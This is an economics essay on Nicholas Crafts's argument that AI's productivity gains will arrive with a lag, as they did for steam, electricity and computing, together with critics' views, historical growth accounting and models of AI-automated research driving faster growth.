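# Nicholas Crafts on artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology whose gains arrive late

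## What Crafts argued in 2021

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads across the whole economy and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists expect artificial intelligence to join them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) used the earlier cases to consider when AI, if it is such a technology, should raise productivity and how it will affect workers.

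Crafts studied the British Industrial Revolution before he turned to artificial intelligence. His 1985 book presented the revolution as more gradual than historians had believed, and the Economic History Society's *A tribute* ranks that reinterpretation as perhaps his most important work. He died on 6 October 2023, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2023). That was ten months after ChatGPT's release, so he never responded to the evidence that has appeared since.

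### Productivity and Solow's remark

Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more capital to use, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same capital and labour yield more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) stands for the second possibility. Nobody observes it directly. Economists take the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital and of labour, each weighted by its share of national income, and call the remainder TFP growth:

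TFP growth = ΔY/Y − s_K (ΔK/K) − s_L (ΔL/L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and s_K and s_L are their shares of income. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and capital earns 30 per cent of income. Capital then accounts for 0.9 points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of 1.4 per cent. Labour productivity has risen by 2 per cent, and capital deepening explains 0.6 points of that. Crafts used this method, called growth accounting, to estimate how much a particular technology had added to growth, and when. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes whatever statisticians measure badly, which is a drawback with new products.

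In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark now known as the Solow paradox. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, thought it less of a paradox than it looked. Computers had already made a relatively large contribution before 1995 compared with steam and electricity, and the real puzzle was why economists had expected more, sooner. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, allowed that steam might count as a forerunner of Solow's paradox, except that steam was not yet visible everywhere in 1800. A technology can be missing from the statistics because few people use it yet, as with early steam, or because many people use it but have not yet learned to profit from it, as with office computers,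 and these two kinds of lag call for different remedies.

### The three claims

Crafts found that steam, electricity and information and communications technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a delay. He described only the lags for steam and electricity as "substantial". *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), the University of Sussex's account of his article, gives three reasons for the delay. Engineers improve the technology in small steps, the quality-adjusted price of equipment falls gradually, and businesses need time to invest in reorganising. Electricity made its big difference in the United States some forty years after Thomas Edison began supplying it in New York, once firms had redesigned their factories. Crafts thought it "quite plausible" that AI would follow the same course.

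He also denied that the Industrial Revolution is a template for a technology doing great harm to workers' living standards. In his 2020 paper, Crafts named Carl Benedikt Frey, and Daron Acemoglu with Pascual Restrepo, among the economists who had recently drawn that parallel. In their account, machines raised output, owners took the gains, wages stood still for decades, and AI will repeat the pattern. Crafts replied that wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly. Any general rise in wages, profits and rents has to come from TFP growth, which was so low before 1830 that machines created no large surplus for owners to keep. The power loom ruined the handloom weavers, and Crafts wrote that the effect of mechanisation was "devastating" for some workers, but new occupations grew as old ones shrank.

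This claim implies only that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for disaster, which does not make it evidence that AI will be safe. On Crafts's figures, steam never raised productivity quickly while displacing many workers. If AI did, the Industrial Revolution would be a poor guide to whether the outcome would be good or bad. Crafts seems to have seen the need for caution, since the policy advice in the University of Sussex account is that governments should reduce the costs of adjustment and help workers move to new jobs.

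Crafts also argued that the Industrial Revolution was important, despite slow productivity growth at the time, because it brought the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. The phrase comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used a version of it in 1925, and the economist Zvi Griliches later applied it to hybrid corn. *The idea of productivity* (2021), a paper from Britain's Productivity Institute, describes the breeders' achievement as a procedure for producing superior corn for one locality after another, which is worth much more than a single superior plant. A method of invention raises output indirectly, by increasing the flow of new technologies. AI might do the same by making research and development more productive, and for that reason Crafts thought it "may be the basis for a Fourth Industrial Revolution".

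Crafts called it "highly likely" that AI would eventually count as a classic general-purpose technology and boost productivity. He was less certain about AI as a method of invention, where he wrote "potentially" and "may".

### A shorter wait than for steam or electricity

Crafts thought AI was early in its life and would have a significant effect on the wider economy "in a not-too-distant future", sooner than steam and electricity had. Readers often take away from the article only that the gains are decades off. The university's account encourages this reading by opening with a warning that the gains could take decades, while Crafts's own remarks appear further down the page. The account's claim that the benefits of past industrial revolutions took up to forty years is also doubtful, because the same account describes steam as making a negligible difference before 1830, sixty-one years after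 James Watt's patent. Forty years is the figure for electricity.

He gave several reasons for expecting this. Western societies had become better at exploiting new technology because they had stronger science, more research and development spending, and more sophisticated capital markets. He thought ICT bore this out, since its impact was relatively large and its rate of technological progress unprecedented, and wrote that "we should expect the same with AI". He added that machine-learning systems are designed to improve themselves over time, so they should advance rapidly.

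These reasons are not equally strong. The claim that societies are getting faster rests on three technologies, only one of which had a fairly short lag, and this is weak evidence of a trend. The remark about machine learning, which most naturally means that such systems get better as they take in more data, bears on one cause of delay on Crafts's list, how quickly the technology improves. It does little about another, the time that firms need to reorganise. A technology that changes every few months might even make some managers put off rebuilding their business around it.

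Crafts gave no date or growth rate for any of this in the article's abstract or in his remarks to the university. "Sooner than electricity" could mean ten years or thirty-five. On the size of the effect, he said only that AI, if it fulfilled its promise, would "alleviate the current productivity slowdown", which sounds like no more than a return to respectable growth. He also warned that hopes for AI did not excuse governments from other reforms, such as dealing with weaker competition in the United States.

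Crafts had been developing the argument before 2021. James Pethokoukis (2020), introducing a podcast interview with him in *Nicholas Crafts*, mentioned that Crafts had recently given a talk to the Bank of England under almost the same title as the later article. Crafts remained hopeful about AI after ChatGPT arrived. In May 2023, in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence and the next Industrial Revolution with Professor Nicholas Crafts* (2023), he and the journalist Will Hutton ended their conversation by discussing how AI could bring about a new Industrial Revolution.

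### What others have made of the argument

The comparison with steam became common soon after ChatGPT's release. Economists abbreviate "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer" in the chatbot's name, and The Economist played on the coincidence in *The AI boom*.

Niall Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, is the most faithful restatement of Crafts. Kishtainy credits Crafts with the finding that steam's effect was slower and smaller than historians had thought. He explains that the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy, so even large gains within them had little effect on overall growth, and the full benefit came only after a wider reorganisation. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required rebuilding production lines,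 and ICT required reshaping firms' administration. Like Crafts, he infers from the comparative speed of ICT that AI's effect will come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts project. He also follows Crafts in treating AI as a new method of invention.

Kishtainy and Crafts disagree about workers' wages. Kishtainy follows the historian Robert Allen, who argues that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose, and began to keep pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Crafts had written his 2020 paper largely to dispute Allen's figures. Kishtainy accepts Crafts's view on the timing of productivity gains but rejects his view on wages, without remarking on the difference.

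Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, took much the same position in his May 2026 speech *Can AI make Cutlery?*, without mentioning Crafts. He counted eight decades from Watt's first engine to steam's major contribution to growth, and four from Edison's power station to a meaningful rise in productivity growth. He thought the cycle of invention and innovation had shortened, "maybe drastically so", but would not infer from this that the productivity figures would change soon. He thought meaningful gains tend to come more from wholly new products and activities than from automating existing tasks, and that these new products and activities need further inventions. Bailey said real wages stagnated as late as the 1840s, and that history "isn't a great help" on jobs.

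By contrast, Robert Atkinson's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) uses the wage argument against people who want to slow AI down. Atkinson, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, relies on the same estimate as Crafts's 2020 paper, that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. He concludes, in agreement with Crafts, that there was too little new output for anyone to capture. He goes further than Crafts in treating worry about AI and wages as a misreading of history. The evidence does not support that step because, as noted above, the lack of a historical precedent does not show that the worry is unfounded.

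### Is AI a general-purpose technology at all?

The argument so far assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam and electricity. Two economists of innovation, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), one of them at Crafts's university, had challenged that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?* a few months before his article came out. They checked AI against the three conditions in the standard definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995: wide applicability, continuing improvement, and a tendency to prompt innovation in the industries that use the technology. They added a condition from later work, that a general-purpose technology should have no close substitute, and also looked at where the delays come from.

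They thought AI had many applications but was not in wide use. Jobs involving AI made up no more than 2.4 per cent of American job advertisements in any sector in 2019, and in a large Census Bureau survey covering 2017, no single AI technology was in use or on trial at more than 3 per cent of firms. Most AI use was in online retail and marketing, where it replaced older software in businesses that already ran on software. They found that AI was improving, but unevenly, because its progress depends on joint advances in algorithms, computer hardware and data. They also judged that AI had close substitutes, because people could still do most of its tasks without it.

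Much of this is out of date. AI adoption has grown far beyond the 2017 and 2019 figures, and low early use was never a strong objection, because steam would have failed the same test in 1800. Steam would also have struggled with the test of substitutes, since mill owners kept using water wheels long after Watt. If a technology can meet the definition only once it has matured, the definition is little help in judging whether a young technology will eventually meet it.

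Their point about innovation has held up better, and it helps Crafts more than it hurts him. An ordinary general-purpose technology makes innovation more rewarding for the industries that use it. They argued that AI takes part in the inventing, by searching through possible combinations of knowledge, which makes it closer to Griliches's method of inventing than to a general-purpose technology. Crafts had applied both labels to AI. Their argument strengthens his case for calling it a method of inventing, though not a general-purpose technology, but they thought AI was then still only an auxiliary tool in research.

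Whether AI counts as a general-purpose technology matters mainly for explaining the lag. With steam and electricity, users caused the delay because they had to buy equipment, train people and redesign the work. Vannuccini and Prytkova argued that with AI the delay comes from producers, who must obtain data, hardware and skilled staff before they have a product worth selling. If they are right, the forty years it took to redesign factories for electricity are a poor guide to AI, and the wait depends on how fast a few companies can build. Ready-made chatbots have weakened that argument, because a firm can now have a working product the same day and still have to reorganise around it.

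Vannuccini and Prytkova preferred to call AI a "large technical system", meaning infrastructure made of interlocking parts, like the Internet. This shifts attention to who controls the parts, and the journal version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (2024), describes an industry "rapidly ossifying" together with its imbalances of power. The shift is useful, but a large technical system can also be a general-purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of large technical systems largely by studying electric power networks, and electricity is widely considered a general-purpose technology.

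An objection from the opposite side is harder for Crafts to answer. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology and that such technologies usually transform economies very gradually, but he argues that AI could also be a rarer, revolutionary technology if it ultimately supplants human labour. Steam engines and computers changed what people did at work, but people were still needed for the remaining tasks. A technology that removed this need would be unlike the earlier ones from which Crafts drew his lags.

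## How late steam, electricity and computers raised productivity

Until the early 2000s nobody had tried to measure how much steam power added to British growth over the long run. Crafts did so in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), using a method that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had recently applied to computers in the United States. His 2001 paper on the Solow paradox had already made a rougher comparison that included electricity. These two papers contain most of the evidence for his view that general-purpose technologies are slow to raise productivity.

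### Why the early effect is small

The method extends growth accounting by giving the new technology an entry of its own:

contribution = s_N × Δ(K_N/L)/(K_N/L) + φ_N × ΔA_N/A_N

K_N is the new kind of capital, such as steam engines, L is labour, and s_N is the share of national income that goes to the owners of that capital. A_N is the TFP of the industry that supplies the technology, and φ_N is that industry's output as a share of GDP. The first term is capital deepening, and the second is the gain from supplying the same power or computing at lower cost.

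Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year in Britain between 1800 and 1830. Owners of steam engines then earned about 0.4 per cent of national income, so capital deepening added 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to the growth of labour productivity. Between 1870 and 1910 horsepower per worker again grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but the owners' share of national income was by then 2.2 per cent, so capital deepening added 0.09 points a year.

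Crafts based the second half of the calculation on the cost of steam power. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. Multiplying that £3.9 fall by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period gives a saving of about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

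An invention can therefore transform an industry but barely affect the national figures. In *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, a later set of lecture slides, Crafts uses a table from other historians showing that the labour needed to spin a given amount of cotton yarn fell from 2,000 hours in 1780 to 135 in 1825. Yet textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers even in 1851.

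A technology's small share of income need not mean a small effect on growth if its use grows fast enough. Computer hardware accounted for only 1 per cent of American income between 1974 and 1990, less than half the share of steam engines in late Victorian Britain. But the stock of hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by 29 per cent a year, so it added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, more than three times what the spread of steam engines added at its fastest.

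### The totals

The table gives Crafts's totals in percentage points a year. The totals for steam and ICT measure the contribution to labour productivity, while those for electricity, from his 2001 paper, measure the contribution to total output. The two measures differ only slightly for electricity. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, put its contribution to labour productivity at 0.54 points for 1899–1929.

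| Technology | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
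| ICT, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| ICT, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| ICT, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam's largest contribution began about eighty years after Watt's patent of 1769. Crafts later raised his estimates to 0.41 percentage points for 1850–70 and 0.31 for 1870–1910, which makes the decline after 1870 gentler but keeps the peak in 1850–70. Electricity's lag was about forty years, from 1881 to the 1920s. In 1881 Edison's company began building the first commercial central power station in the United States, according to the US Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

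Railways supplied most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870: 0.16 of the 0.20 points in 1830–50, and 0.26 of the 0.38 in 1850–70. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, so railways raised productivity within a few decades of their arrival. Most of steam's eighty-year lag had passed before that line opened. The lag was largely a wait for a further invention, and more eager adoption of Watt's engines could not have shortened that wait.

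Computers contributed a lot to productivity growth early on by comparison. In 1974–90, the period in which Solow made his remark, ICT accounted for half of the growth in American labour productivity. Crafts thought that economists who had expected more had overlooked how little weight a new kind of capital has in a large economy. He accepted that the paradox was real in one respect, because economists had found little sign of spillovers from computers, meaning productivity gains to users beyond what they paid for, such as those from redesigning a factory.

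Part of ICT's lead over the older technologies comes from better statistics. American statisticians use price indices that count a faster computer sold at the same price as a price cut, and no such indices exist for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated the effect by looking at Britain, which still used traditional methods and recorded a much slower fall in computer prices. The American method raises ICT's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without this increase, ICT's contribution before 1995 would still be well above steam's but only about equal to electricity's.

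These totals don't measure how much poorer a country would have been without the technology, because if nobody had built railways, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a return on it. Social savings, an older measure used by economic historians, leaves out capital deepening and counts only the fall in cost compared with the next best method, such as canals. Crafts thought many economists would want an answer between the two. If only the cost savings count, steam's contribution in 1850–70 falls to 0.20 points and ICT's in 1974–90 to 0.27, or a little under 0.2 after the correction for prices. Early computers then look no better than steam at its best, and only the ICT boom of the late 1990s is clearly ahead.

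The length of ICT's lag is also open to argument. Crafts concluded in 2002 that the wait for significant gains had shortened from one technology to the next, and he later gave this as one reason to expect AI's gains sooner. But his accounts for ICT begin in 1974, and firms could buy computers from the early 1950s. ICT made its largest contribution in the late 1990s, some forty-five years after computers first went on sale. Measured from the first commercial version to the peak, ICT took about as long as electricity, though it compares well in how much it added before the peak. The peak was also short, since his slides put ICT's contribution at 1.50 percentage points a year for 1995–2004 and only 0.64 for 2004–12.

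### Engines that burned too much coal

Watt's steam engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, compared with about 30 for its predecessor, the Newcomen engine. It still used too much coal for most manufacturers, who could get cheaper power from a water wheel. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830, by which time steam had only just matched water as a source of power. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's invention Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 per cent lower.

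Engineers eventually solved the problem by running engines at higher pressure, which required much stronger boilers. Arthur Woolf pioneered such engines in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. The engines did not make economic sense in textile mills until the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s, and engineers did not raise pressures much until after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why high pressure worked. Coal consumption then fell to 5 pounds and, by the early twentieth century, to 2. The annual cost of a horsepower fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Even so, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power in 1870, while farms and most services used hardly any.

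High cost can delay the gains from a new technology, but this delay disappears if the technology becomes cheap quickly. Crafts remarked that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. High cost held steam back for decades. Cheap chips removed that obstacle for computers, but firms still had to work out how to use them.

### Factories built for the wrong machine

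The economic historian Paul David identified electricity as a precedent for that difficulty in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". David and Wright (1999) developed the comparison in more detail in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

In a steam-powered factory, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. Engineers called this group drive, and it missed most of electricity's benefits. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved in a line, and they could alter one department without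 stopping the rest.

To get these gains a firm generally needed a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to abandon it. Cheap electricity from central power stations also did not become widely available until about 1914 to 1917. Many firms then built new factories during the investment boom of the 1920s. Devine (1983) found that steam engines provided around 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, and that electric motors provided about 78 per cent by 1929. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades to more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

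Crafts's high figure for electricity in the 1920s depends on this episode. David and Wright compared industries and found that productivity growth sped up most in those that adopted unit drive most widely. This implied that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts included a spillover of 0.7 points in electricity's total of 0.98. Without the spillover, electricity added only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s.

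Crafts's later slides give a spillover of only 0.36 points and a total of 0.64. They also put electricity's contribution at 0.40 points a year for 1899–1919, before the factories changed, and at 0.28 for the 1920s without the spillover. So the only evidence that electricity's main effect took forty years to arrive is one estimated spillover, which Crafts later nearly halved. The history of factory design makes a late gain very plausible, but its size is much less certain.

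David and Wright concluded that the surge came from electrification and a new labour market together. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers, while American high schools were turning out more of the literate, adaptable workers that the new factories needed.

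Britain built its national grid late, but then electrified its factories faster than the United States had and caught up by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose too, but only to 1.9 per cent a year. David and Wright attribute this partly to Britain having let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them with new forms of technical training. A country that adopts a technology late can shorten the lag by copying what others have learned, but it may still gain less from the technology. David and Wright also objected to forecasters who used the history of the electric motor to predict when computers would raise productivity. They argued that the parallel is a reason to think disappointment can be premature, but doesn't establish that a surge will follow.

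### Spending that the statistics miss

Reorganisation takes time and distorts productivity figures while it is under way. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and it assigns 5 of them to redesign its work around new software. Output falls to 95 units with the same number of employees, so measured labour productivity drops by 5 per cent. Those 5 people are producing a better way to run the firm, but statisticians do not count that as output. If the redesigned firm later makes 110 units with 100 people, the statistics show a jump in efficiency, although part of the increase is a return on the earlier work.

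Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 article, because measured productivity first falls below its true path and later rises above it. David and Wright had reviewed related theories of general-purpose technologies in 1999. Some attributed early slowdowns to the diversion of resources into acquiring knowledge, and others to poor measurement of capital and new products.

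The J-curve is a real effect, but it can easily become an excuse for weak productivity growth. A disappointing technology would also produce weak growth, so a dip in the figures is no evidence that a rise will follow. To show that a J-curve is at work, researchers need evidence of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked for it in the stock market, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm than its buildings and equipment are worth if it has built up valuable ways of working. That is a reasonable test, although share prices also reflect hopes that never come true.

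### Wages during the lag

Crafts blamed slow wage growth in the Industrial Revolution on slow productivity growth, whereas Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, had blamed the way the gains were divided. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named this stagnation after Friedrich Engels, who had described it in 1845. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the profit rate doubled and labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

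Allen's explanation centres on a shortage of capital. In his model, new technology was of little use without new capital, because employers could not easily use labour instead of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for mills, machines and housing had to come from profits and rents. While capital was scarce, its owners earned high returns and reinvested part of them. By the middle of the century investment had caught up with technology, and wages began to follow productivity. Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduced the timing of the changes in between.

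Crafts replied in 2020 with newer estimates of national income, which reduce the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46 to 38 per cent. He also argued that Allen had measured wages against the cost of living, which is the right way to judge living standards, when labour's share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the country produces. The two measures diverged in Britain because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44 per cent, wages relative to the prices of British output by 40 per cent, and wages relative to the cost of living by 27 per cent. Labour's share was therefore about the same in 1860 as in 1770, at roughly 60 per cent. Capital's share grew from 17 to 31 per cent, but at the expense of landowners.

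Allen had foreseen the objection about prices and reported that labour's share also fell in current prices, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The dispute is therefore partly about which estimates of national income to trust. The other evidence supports Crafts on this point, including Allen's own later work, which used contemporary tables of income by social class and put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

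Allen's account holds up better on living standards. Crafts's own figures show that the purchasing power of wages rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker rose by almost 10 per cent. The gap had nearly closed by 1850, but by then many people had spent their whole working lives with wages lagging behind output per worker.

Crafts attributed both low numbers to TFP growth of less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830. This explains why there was little to share out, but not who got it. Population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, over twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. Crafts estimated that, under the earlier economy's conditions, this population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter over the fifty years to 1820. Instead they rose by 12 per cent, which he considered a good outcome. But that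 was an average, and handloom weavers' pay differed greatly from it, rising from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805 and falling back to 75 by 1830.

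## AI that speeds up research, and the case for much faster growth

On Crafts's figures, ICT added less than two percentage points to annual growth even at its peak. Crafts suggests that AI may be a new method of invention, in which case its contribution could be larger.

### Earlier methods of invention

Systematic experiment is an early example. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton built a model water wheel and varied its speed, its load and the flow of water one at a time, measuring the power on each trial. He found that a wheel fed from above did about twice as much work as one pushed from below. His procedure was more useful than this result because he could apply it again to windmills and Newcomen's engine. In the later nineteenth century German dye makers, and Edison in the United States, set up laboratories where employees worked full-time on inventing things. Researchers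 later used computers to run calculations that nobody could have finished by hand.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argued that AI belongs on this list. They judged research tools by whether they change how people do research and how many fields can use them. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for medical research, changed how biologists work but is of no use in fields such as aircraft design. Lenses were useful in spectacles but much more important in microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new subjects to science. Cockburn and his co-authors expected deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to have a similarly wide effect because difficulties with classification and prediction slow research in many fields. Their main example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks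 to predict which molecules might work as drugs.

Their evidence was thin, as they acknowledged. They counted scientific papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that work on learning systems shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. This shows that researchers were trying the tool, but not that they were inventing more with it, and no drug found by such methods had reached the market. They also warned that firms have good reason to keep their data private. Anyone could copy Smeaton's procedure from his published paper, but a neural network is of limited use to a researcher who cannot get the data.

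### How long a boost lasts

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues compared AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity while workplaces were installing them. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but its growth returned to the old rate. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because dynamos kept improving and prompted other inventions. The microscope made research more productive, and they expect more productive research to raise growth permanently. They concluded that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that businesses will probably take a long time to absorb it.

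Whether a better research method raises growth for good depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe research with this equation:

g = S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is the stock of ideas and S is research effort. λ measures the returns to effort, and is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. If S stays constant and β is above zero, growth slowly fades. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, and its long-run rate is λ/β times the rate at which that number grows. If the share of people who do research is constant, growth therefore depends on population growth. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek use this figure in their 2023 review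 of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

Suppose a new method lets every researcher do the work of two, so that S doubles once. Growth jumps at first, but ideas then become harder to find sooner than they otherwise would have. Technology ends up about 26 per cent more advanced than it would have been (a factor of 2^(1/3)), and growth returns to its old rate. In this model, a single new method of invention therefore has the same kind of one-time effect as a very good ordinary invention. Growth stays higher only if the method keeps improving, further methods follow, or ever more people go into research. All of these happened after the Industrial Revolution, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from the new methods.

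### Machines that replace researchers

Explosive growth, which economists often put at 30 per cent a year or more, requires a bigger change. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, explained why in a June 2026 lecture at the Bank of England. In *Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek divided economic history by what was scarce. Land limited output before industrialisation, and labour has limited it since, because firms can build more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do any job, firms could in effect manufacture labour too. Garfinkel had this possibility in mind when he called AI potentially revolutionary. Korinek listed slow diffusion, the main subject of Crafts's history, among the temporary barriers that would keep people in work.

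One route to faster growth discussed in the lecture is machines that build more machines, which requires no speed-up in research. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which natural resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines do everything else. Long-run growth is then TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by about 1.5 per cent a year with capital's share at the current 33 per cent, and by 20 per cent with a share of 95 per cent. The 95 per cent case would require robots that can mine, build and repair as well as AI that can think.

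The other route is machines that improve themselves, and here the research equation changes. If computers can do research, S no longer depends on the number of people. It can grow with the economy's output, and so with A. Putting A in place of S, with population constant, makes growth proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, each advance makes possible more extra research than the next advance requires, and growth speeds up. If λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, so each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes under six, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within 24 years. Economists call the path towards the end of that series a singularity, though no real economy could reach the end. If λ = 1 and β = 3, which matches the estimate for the whole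 economy, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to a quarter of what it was, and the feedback dies out.

The equation simplifies by treating technology as one thing, assuming that research gets a constant share of output, and keeping λ and β fixed forever. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Trammell said he thought its worst fault was that it puts no limit on how much research can go on at once. However many engineers a firm sends to improve an assembly line, he said, they can achieve only so much in five minutes. But he thought the fault could mislead in either direction, because a larger AI system might avoid the slow communication that makes large groups of human researchers hard to coordinate. Research also has a commercial limit. Firms pay for it because they expect to profit from their lead for a while, and few would pay if rivals overtook every invention within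 weeks.

Estimates of λ/β vary widely. If the ratio is one third, automating research but not production has little long-run effect. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent. The ratio may be nearer three fifths after allowing for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands, which AI companies could avoid by copying their best system. That is still too low for the feedback to sustain itself. But the ratio appears to be about 5 in semiconductors and above 1 in software, where the computing power needed for a given AI task has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency. Trammell and Korinek caution that these industries may have benefited from ideas developed elsewhere, which would make the estimates too high. AI research may also need fresh data from the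 rest of the economy, and the supply of that data grows only as fast as the economy does.

Even a feedback loop that eventually dies out could start with a large burst of research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. Such a burst might last long enough to produce the robots needed to automate everything else.

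In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the equation to several industries whose inventions help one another. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. In their simulation, fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent of research elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research and gives no date for it.

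Crafts's argument allows for a modest boost, which he predicted when he wrote that AI could relieve the productivity slowdown. It also allows for a lasting rise in growth, provided that AI keeps improving as a research tool or leads to further tools. It neither supports explosive growth nor rules it out, because none of his cases shows what happens when research no longer needs people. Laboratories and computers made researchers more productive without making them unnecessary.

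### Bottlenecks

Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on reading, calculation and writing code and 20 on growing cells. If AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it runs five times faster and no better AI can improve on that. An AI that does the first part only ten times faster cuts the project to 28 days, which is already most of the possible saving.

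The usual reply is that AI can take over the remaining steps in turn. Robots might handle the cells, or simulations might replace some of the experiments. If the 20 days fell to 5, the project would run twenty times faster than it did originally. But this takes time, and Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. He notes, for example, that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion almost instantly.

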